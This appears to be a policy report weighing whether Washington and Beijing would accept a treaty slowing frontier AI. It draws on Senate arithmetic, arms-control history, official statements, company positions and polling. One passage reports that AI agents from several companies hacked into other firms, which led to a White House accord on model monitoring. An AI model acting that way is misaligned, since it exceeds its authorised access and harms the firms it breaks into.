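The election therefore makes a law much easier to pass if the president signs it. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. That would take 67 senators, the same number as for a treaty, and 290 members of the House, including about 31 Republicans. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but the president could still veto the law.

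Executive agreements suit an incident channel, since two governments can exchange warnings without giving orders to any company, but legal limits make them less suited to a slowdown. A 1961 law forbids the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Lawyers would argue over whether a frontier model counts as an armament. A slowdown would also need legal power over private data centres, which an executive agreement does not create.

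### What happened to earlier agreements

SALT II, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, shows how events outside a treaty can narrow the range of terms the Senate will accept. President Carter signed it in June 1979, when his party held 58 Senate seats, but the Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only nine votes to six. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never voted. Senators were no longer willing to reward Moscow, even though the weapons limits had not changed. A Chinese move against Taiwan could reduce Senate support for an AI treaty in the same way. Both superpowers nevertheless kept broadly to the SALT II limits until 1986, so a failed ratification does not always end restraint.

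In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions and needed 67 votes for approval. Only four of 55 Republicans supported it. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Polls at the time showed roughly four in five Americans in favour of the treaty. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume for more than two decades after the vote, partly because it led in weapons design and so lost little by not testing, far less than it would lose by slowing AI development.

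The encouraging case is New START, which the Senate approved in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 of 42 Republicans in favour. To win them over, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might need a similar promise of domestic spending, such as more money for military AI that the treaty allowed. It would get about 70 votes in the 2027 Senate if Republicans supported it at the same rate as New START, and about 59 if they supported it at the same rate as the test ban treaty.

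The middle route also has an arms control precedent. Both houses approved the interim SALT I agreement of 1972 by joint resolution, which works like an ordinary law. Senator Henry Jackson had the resolution amended to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits on long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. His concern was relative gains, and senators would probably make a similar demand about compute.

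The United States could easily join and leave the Paris climate agreement. Negotiators kept the emissions targets non-binding, partly so that Obama could join without Senate approval. Trump took the country out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump left again in January 2026. Executive orders on AI are just as easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order when he returned to office (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership*, 2025).

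A treaty is harder to enter than an executive agreement but may be little harder to leave. Presidents George W. Bush and Trump withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, respectively, without a Senate vote. Congress can try to restrict withdrawal. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. The ease of withdrawal matters for a long slowdown such as Plan A, which would have to survive two or three presidential elections, since the presidency changed party in five of the last seven.

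### What Washington has said and done

Since January 2025 the administration has opposed any international body with power over American AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. But in the same week Trump proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, so he evidently accepts international verification in some fields.

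The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the domestic side of this policy. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts it with Biden's approach. Biden's officials saw AI as a race in which the United States could lead without ever winning, so they tried to slow China while managing risks at home. Trump's officials believe somebody will win, which makes safety rules look like a greater handicap. It has also made them readier to do business with China, on the theory that the winner will be the country whose technology everyone uses. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, also from July 2025, gives the aim as "continued technological dominance".

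In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). In June he signed a version that lets companies voluntarily share models with strong cyber capabilities before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still presented the goal as continued global dominance.

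The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms. Trump had ordered officials to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models as well as future ones. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

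Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centres that a compute cap would cover, attended the meeting without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. The accord does not limit what anyone may train, and Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology.

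The government has since become more demanding. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force began work that month on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

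In about six months, the administration moved from voluntary sharing of some models to deadlines for audits. Every step was domestic except the dialogue and incident channel it agreed with Beijing in September. Audits could one day help the United States prove its compliance with a treaty, but Beijing is unlikely to trust auditors hired by American companies. By contrast with the move toward audits, the founding memorandum of the Justice Department's new AI task force stresses protecting American leadership from foreign misuse and asks for legal proposals "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

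### The case for American primacy

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI believe that security and freedom both depend on American leadership. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, made this case in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president in January 2025. It argued that the United States grew rich and powerful by leading the machine age, electrification and the spread of computers. AGI would be the next such technology, it said, and whoever led it would shape the "destiny of free versus authoritarian nations".

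SCSP considers the American lead real but insecure. American companies have better models, more private money and better chips. China has national programmes aimed at AGI and far more electricity, about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 compared with 4,439 in the United States. The memo therefore calls for several government projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, and for options to disrupt or destroy hostile AGI systems. On this view, a joint slowdown would stop the United States from using its advantages while China caught up in the areas where it is behind.

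When Trump signed the accord, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and added that there would probably be no second place. According to Roussel and colleagues' model, someone who believes this should choose restraint only if losing control would be very harmful, and Trump rarely speaks as if he thinks it would be.

Some advocates of American primacy would not change their minds even if they thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Senator Ted Cruz has said that he would rather die and become American paperclips than Chinese ones, according to RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He was referring to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. Someone who means this prefers an American catastrophe to a Chinese one, so better evidence of danger would not persuade him to stop.

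The argument is strongest against a slowdown in which the United States stops and has to trust that China has stopped too, and weaker against agreements that don't affect the American lead. SCSP wants international cooperation on AGI security, including shared information, joint research and common standards, and it wants to keep dangerous systems from spreading. Werbach also sees room for the two countries to work together on preventing AI accidents and on standard tests, but warns that hacking and persuasion tools have military uses that neither side is likely to give up. A government committed to primacy could therefore accept warnings, testing standards and limits on third parties, but would probably reject a cap on its own best models.

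RealClearWire's article, by the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, proposes a larger deal meant to suit Trump's outlook. The deal would ban only superintelligence, leaving the commercial race alone, and the United States would enforce it by threatening cyberattacks on data centres. Trump's reputation as a hard bargainer might help him win support at home. The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, partly because few conservatives suspected him of being soft on Moscow. But this reputation would help only if Trump wanted the deal, and his statements since the article appeared suggest that he doesn't.

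### What the companies want

The signatories of the accord disagree about what should follow it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might face antitrust suits. Amodei also wants to keep the lead over China, so he would support a short pause or a slowdown that bound China too, but probably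 not terms that let China catch up.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company can judge for itself when to wait, the government has little to negotiate. But a company bears the full cost of its own delay, while a disaster would harm everyone.

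Financial pressure could weaken support for limits even among the companies that favour them. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Future shareholders would lose money in a long pause. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

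The industry has taken its disagreement into elections. Leading the Future, a network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million in the midterms on candidates who might favour light federal rules. Public First, which Amodei and others fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter ones. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, so staff can also limit a company's political activity. Both networks focus mainly on domestic rules rather than a treaty with China.

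### Whether voters would reward restraint

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI developed carefully. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed about 2,000 adults around the start of October 2025, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The wording makes agreement easy, because few people would say they want an unsafe machine.

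Gallup and SCSP asked a better question, which mentioned a drawback of regulation. In April and May 2025, they asked some 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. This is strong evidence that people will accept some delay, especially since one of the poll's sponsors argues for American dominance. But the question was about domestic rules, and people might be less willing to accept slower progress if China did not slow down too.

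Answers also shift with the wording. YouGov polls in April 2023 found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 adults that month and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, with a fifth choosing a neutral answer. Guerreschi reports that 77 per cent of voters support a strong international agreement, but he gives neither the question's wording nor the sample.

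By November 2026 opinion had hardened. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would harm society more than help it, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, NDTV Profit reports. In another exit poll result, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Yet polls before the election suggested that AI did not rank high among the issues that decide people's votes, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Both can be true, because people readily call a subject important when a pollster names it. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike because of their effect on electricity bills.

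Democrats have drawn the bolder conclusion from the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and that Senator Ed Markey promised the technology companies many subpoenas. The election is a poor test of their claim because Democrats would probably have done well without AI as an issue. Voters were also angry about high prices and the war with Iran, according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

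The campaign spending is weak evidence either way. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and at least 41 won, but many had safe seats. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. The clearest contest over AI was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him.

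A senator can lose votes by backing a treaty that most voters support. Suppose 60 per cent of a state's voters favour an AI treaty and 30 per cent oppose it. If the issue would change the votes of 2 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents, a senator who backs the treaty gains 1.2 per cent of the state's voters and loses 3 per cent. The test ban treaty failed despite broad support because few people based their vote on it.

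Republican senators would cast the deciding votes on an AI treaty in 2027, and many of them worry more about their party's primaries than about national opinion. A few Republicans have moved towards stricter rules. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making AI providers liable for harm, and Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, supported state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million to support him. But regulating companies at home is much easier to defend to Republican voters than accepting limits alongside China, and a treaty would need 11 Republican senators to accept such limits.

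## What the Chinese government would accept

A Chinese leader who wanted an AI agreement would not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a US president needs to ratify a treaty. We know less about whether he would want one, because the Chinese government reveals little about how it makes such decisions, and its official statements fit two quite different accounts of its interests.

### A tie or independence

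On one account, China should welcome a slowdown agreement. It is behind, has far fewer chips, and would be badly exposed if the United States built superintelligence first. A treaty that kept the two countries level would remove that danger. In the earlier bargaining example, the follower could expect 27 out of 100 from a race and 50 from an enforced tie. The fear of American dominance does exist. One participant at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 told Fortune (2026) that China would not let America monopolise the technology.

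On the other account, a treaty would take away things that Chinese leaders value more than a tie. Friedman argues that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, to growth and to a modern military, and that it uses AI to strengthen the state at home. Foreign inspectors would threaten most of these aims, so Beijing might prefer weaker AI it fully controls to stronger AI it has to share.

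The two accounts differ mainly over how much inspection would harm the Party. If Chinese leaders rate the resulting loss of secrecy and control at 10, a tie would still be worth 40 to them. If they rate it above 23, they would rather race, even expecting to lose. Washington would probably offer them less than a tie.

### Who speaks for China

Xi Jinping's statements matter most. In his speech to the Shanghai conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for early warning and emergency response systems and for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. She cautions that "control" has many meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic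 technology, and that Xi may not share the worries of foreign safety researchers.

Xi wants AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He did not propose a pause, a cap on training or foreign inspection. He asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials use for measures such as American chip controls.

Other Chinese leaders have made similar statements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, collected them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. Even these statements, which MIRI chose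 because they are encouraging, committed China to very little. Xi had gone further in November 2024, when he agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That was a real limit, but it required no inspection and probably ruled out nothing China wanted to do.

In its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full, the Chinese government calls AI "an international public good". It supports risk assessment, graded risk management and sharing information about threats, and it lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, but none of this would restrict which AI systems a country could train.

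No single Chinese ministry could negotiate a far-reaching AI agreement alone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese bodies involved in AI policy, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security ministries and the army. The Foreign Ministry handles most of the diplomacy, but it could hardly open a military data centre to foreign inspectors.

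Scholars at state institutions speak more freely. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in February 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Zeng also helps lead CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe and may be influencing the leadership.

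Other scholars think first about the balance of power. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. They want China to improve its own AI combat capability considerably while promoting global rules for AI weapons. They see these goals as compatible, and Beijing may too.

Chinese companies have only recently joined the discussion. Xiao Qian (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu now talk publicly about AGI, safety testing and responsible deployment. At an industry meeting in Beijing in January 2026, participants talked more about catching up. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu said a main bottleneck was production capacity, especially the lithography machines that print chips. He also thought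 too few people in China were willing to take very risky bets on new ideas.

### What Beijing has done

China has put most of its diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that at least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July. The United States and the EU's members have not signed.

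WAICO's stated aims include closer cooperation and wider access to AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and has promised 30 of those countries a Chinese weather-warning system. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over global rules and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. WAICO shows that Beijing will readily join a body that it leads and that does not restrict Chinese developers. The organisation could also make an American lead less profitable by winning customers for Chinese models, though it would do little to protect China against an American superintelligence.

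At home, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Werbach points to a legally required register of algorithms and official assessments of chatbots before public release. The rules were written mainly for applications, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, says China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. For the most advanced systems, China relies more on guidance and voluntary promises. China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made such promises. The rules are good evidence that Beijing can make its companies obey, but weaker evidence that it fears losing control of superintelligence.

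Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. A government that thought these models were close to dangerous would probably stop this, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Schaefer sees a commercial reason to continue, because cheap Chinese models could make the world depend on Chinese technology while the United States offers few open alternatives. She also sees growing pressure to stop releasing the weights, because frontier training is expensive and stronger models are riskier to release. Reports suggest that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models. Arcesati cannot tell whether the motive would be fear of the models or fear of losing Chinese know-how.

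China's chip policy supports the view that Beijing values independence more than speed. In July 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. A government that cared only about catching up would have taken every American chip it could get. A year later Huawei displayed a large, domestically made computing system at the Shanghai conference. Beijing has not rejected American suppliers, however. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* praised a joint project between Nvidia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. An offer to relax chip controls would therefore be useful in a negotiation, but probably less so each year, and Beijing is unlikely to stop building its own chips in return.

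### Liu Chong's proposal

The most specific Chinese proposal so far comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). CICIR is a state think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Liu published the proposal in September 2026, just after Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI incident channel. Choi describes it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, an article for the South Korean news agency Newspim that cites the *South China Morning Post*.

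Before the two countries set rules, Liu wants them to agree on how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. He thinks AI changes too fast for a fixed red line, so he proposes responses that become stronger as the risk grows. Neither country would have to share its core technology or model weights, or copy the other's industrial policy. The arrangement should survive even if the technological rivalry gets worse.

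Without shared terms, the two governments may define an incident differently, and each may accuse the other of hiding events that the other never thought it had to report. These false accusations would make it much harder to sign any later treaty with penalties. It also matters that someone in Liu's position is willing to discuss when training should stop.

Graded responses are easier to evade than a fixed limit on compute, though, because they depend on how dangerous a model seems. A government that wants to continue can judge its own model slightly less dangerous, whereas both sides can see when somebody has crossed a compute limit. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. American negotiators would probably see this as a request for disclosures that China would not have to match.

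Liu refuses to share parameters, but several of the checks that Scher and Thiergart describe, such as limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, would work without revealing them. Liu has not endorsed such checks, and a researcher's article is not an official offer. Governments can use think tanks to test reactions to an idea and disown it later. But a think tank so close to the security services is unlikely to propose something that the leadership has already ruled out.

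Liu's earlier work on nuclear talks with the United States may help to explain his caution. Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* describes a worry among Chinese scholars that Washington might consider striking first if it will not accept China's ability to retaliate. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to hide it. China has refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing thinks about data centres in the same way, it will resist inspection most strongly while it is behind in AI, which is also when a slowdown would help it most.

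### Consent and credibility under one-party rule

The two-level game has far fewer domestic players in Beijing than in Washington. Xi dominates the Party's top leaders, who make the decisions, and the legislature that formally ratifies treaties follows their lead. Xi could promise a ten-year slowdown without worrying about the next election. But selectorate theory suggests that the generals and security chiefs he relies on, who would lose money or secrecy under a treaty, could count for more than the many citizens it would make safer.

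A leader who can easily sign a deal can also easily abandon it. In December 2022 Xi's government dropped most of its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after defending it for almost three years. An American president can leave treaties too, but critics in Congress, the courts and the press at least make the decision public.

The bigger difficulty is knowing whether China is keeping its word. An American company that broke a training cap would have to hide it from reporters, courts and its own employees. In China the Party controls the courts and the press, and a whistleblower who spoke to foreigners could face espionage charges. Washington would therefore need more inspection in China than Beijing would need in the United States, but Beijing has more to fear from being inspected. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating would require more openness from China, which can tolerate less of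 it.

The 2015 cyber agreement shows that China's leader can make a commitment without anyone's vote, but that other governments may be unable to check whether China keeps it. Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal trade secrets. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Beijing denied it, and the agreement contained no procedure for finding out who was right.

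*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would face the same problem. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators, adequately independent of politicians, would license AI development, largely according to how much compute a model uses. They could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. China's regulators have harsh powers, but none is independent of the Party. In 2020 they stopped the share sale of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Regulators that act so quickly on the leadership's wishes could also overlook an AI project that the leadership wanted.

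Even if Xi meant to comply, local officials might not. They are promoted for bringing growth and investment to their regions, and an AI company or a large data centre brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Companies could use smuggled chips or split up training jobs to stay below the limit, while their own compliance committees approved the paperwork. This would be another form of involuntary defection, which in Washington is most likely to happen at ratification.

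A treaty could work with China's Party-led system instead of demanding independent regulators. It could require inspections by central government teams, which have worked before, and offer local authorities monitoring equipment and training as technical help. The Party committees already inside technology firms could enforce the rules if the leadership wanted them to. International inspectors already visit some Chinese civilian nuclear sites, working with agencies under Party-led ministries. This precedent is limited because China is a recognised nuclear power and chooses which civilian sites to open to inspection.

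Friedman argues that China can direct companies and allocate land and electricity on a huge scale, but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about work with military links. Beijing could probably stop its own developers faster than Washington could stop American ones, but it would probably find it much harder to prove that it had.

China's incentive to comply with a deal could also weaken over time. While China needs foreign chips, other countries can punish a breach by cutting off supplies, but that threat becomes less serious as Chinese chipmaking improves.

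### Whether understanding would be enough

Supporters of the AI Futures Project's Plan A think Chinese leaders do not yet appreciate what superintelligence would mean and will want a deal once they do. Some evidence supports the first claim. Werbach finds that Chinese developers are less focused on AGI than American ones and that China treats AI as a means rather than an end. The introduction to Di's *China’s AI Strategy* likewise describes a leadership that seems to favour practical uses of AI over pursuing superintelligence.

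Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still refuse to expose sensitive research, limit military development or weaken the Party's control. Liu's article partly supports this reply, since he takes the risks of superintelligence seriously and still rules out any sharing of parameters.

Chinese leaders' specific beliefs about superintelligence would matter as much as whether they were alarmed. In the bargaining example, they would accept inspection in return for a tie as long as they lost no more than 23 by being inspected. If they decided that racing would destroy 30 per cent of the prize instead of 10, racing would be worth 21 to them and they would accept a loss from inspection of up to 29, only a little more. If they also saw a one in five chance that a race would destroy things they already have worth another 100, such as the survival of the regime,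 racing would be worth only 1 and they would accept a loss of up to 49. Leaders who thought of superintelligence mainly as a powerful weapon might instead conclude that they needed their own sooner.

Speeches are poor evidence on this question because Chinese leaders would probably warn about loss of control whether or not they would sign an agreement. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that they would sign once convinced and that they would refuse anyway. If she expects such a warning with 90 per cent probability in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, hearing one should raise her belief that they would sign only from 50 to 53 per cent. An offer to host a trial inspection would be much more informative. If she expects one with 30 per cent probability in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, it should raise her belief from 50 to 86 per cent.

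The timing of Beijing's new interest in safety is similarly ambiguous. Lu notes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and began to stress it as the models approached the frontier. Experience with stronger systems may have made officials more concerned about safety. She thinks they may also want to look responsible to foreign customers, and that it is too early to say whether they will act on the concern.

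Decisions that required Beijing to give something up would help show which explanation is right. One example would be delaying a strong Chinese model because it behaved dangerously in tests, while American companies were still releasing theirs. If Beijing stopped the publication of open weights, a ban that also covered Chinese users would suggest fear of the models, while a ban on foreign access alone would suggest fear of losing technology. Internal Party texts and military budgets would also be better evidence than speeches to foreign guests. Leaders who had come to fear superintelligence but still rejected a deal would probably warn about superintelligence in those texts while spending more on a national project.

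The most direct test would be for the United States to offer to let China partly catch up in AI, with inspections that revealed neither model weights nor military work. If Chinese leaders had already acknowledged the danger and still refused, neither ignorance of the danger nor fear of revealing those secrets could explain the refusal.

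## How crises and timing change what governments will sign

Washington and Beijing might accept terms they would refuse today after a serious accident, or once the race had grown too expensive. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that international institutions for AI tend to fail when people design them before political incentives have shifted. He expects little from rules agreed before powerful AI arrives, and more from narrow deals that governments make in response to something AI has done.

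Like Chatham House, he argues that the United States and China see too little to gain from a treaty. He adds that the middle powers have no leverage over either. His remaining argument is that governments are still working out how much AI matters, and each time one changes its mind, it also changes what it would trade away. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation about consumer markets, and officials settled its compromises on that basis. Once AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over and treated the law as economic and security policy. They saw little reason to respect bargains that others had struck for other purposes, and the act almost failed. A treaty that took years to negotiate could go through several upheavals like this.

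Leicht names four events that could bring governments together: AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, a race that starts to hurt the countries leading it, and economic disruption that sets off mass migration. He expects many small agreements, each covering one problem.

Leicht's rule is too broad. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept military bases off the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed any there. No disaster prompted either treaty, and both still hold. But they prohibited things that the great powers did not much want to do. Leicht's argument is more convincing for limits on something a leading state is eager to do, such as developing frontier AI.

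### The battleship treaty of 1922

Leicht opens with the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War ended in 1918, the victors kept building battleships against each other. Leicht says they stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for a larger fleet. This is broadly right, but it leaves out Japan, whose position was closest to China's today.

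Britain had heavy war debts and could not outbuild the Americans, so it was ready to accept a navy no larger than theirs. The United States wanted to end Britain's alliance with Japan, and Congress no longer wanted to pay for the huge building programme begun in 1916. Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its navy took up about a third of government spending.

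The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength because its planners believed an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. An American attacker would be only 1.43 times as strong if Japan had 70 per cent, but 1.67 times as strong if it had 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent partly because the United States had the industry to build a much larger lead without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so Washington knew how far Japan would give way.

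Japan signed because it was behind and expected to fall further behind. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if they decided they could not catch up in AI, but Kokotajlo thinks they currently expect their position to improve.

Preparation also helped. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 with a detailed plan that named ships to scrap. The powers signed 12 weeks later, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1.

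The Washington treaty stopped most battleship building for more than a decade. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed over those until the London treaty of 1930 limited them too. Many Japanese officers and nationalists considered the London terms a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed them through. In December 1934 Japan, which now demanded naval equality, gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington limits ended in 1936. The limits had suited a Japanese government that needed to save money, but not the military men who later gained power.

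Rising costs are less likely to stop an AI race than a naval one. Governments paid for battleships out of taxes, but private investors pay for most data centres, so a government would save little by agreeing to stop.

### How a crisis becomes an agreement

A sudden shock can change governments' incentives faster than gradually rising costs can. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines three past crises to see when this happens.

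| Crisis | Harm | Existing institutions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed and credit froze in all major economies | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries infected within a day | A new British cyber agency and informal contacts between experts | Stronger crisis response in Britain, but little new international governance |
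| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Little lasting international machinery |

The amount of harm does not decide whether governments cooperate. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises, but governments disputed its origins, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's health service £92 million, and a lone researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name. Politicians let technical experts lead the response to WannaCry.

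Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when nobody can deny the problem, all major powers suffer about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and institutions for coordination already exist. The list is plausible, but three cases chosen for their differences cannot show which condition matters most. Cooperation may also be harder on AI than it was in the financial crisis, because every government wanted the banks to work again, whereas a government may want its own AI to stay ahead.

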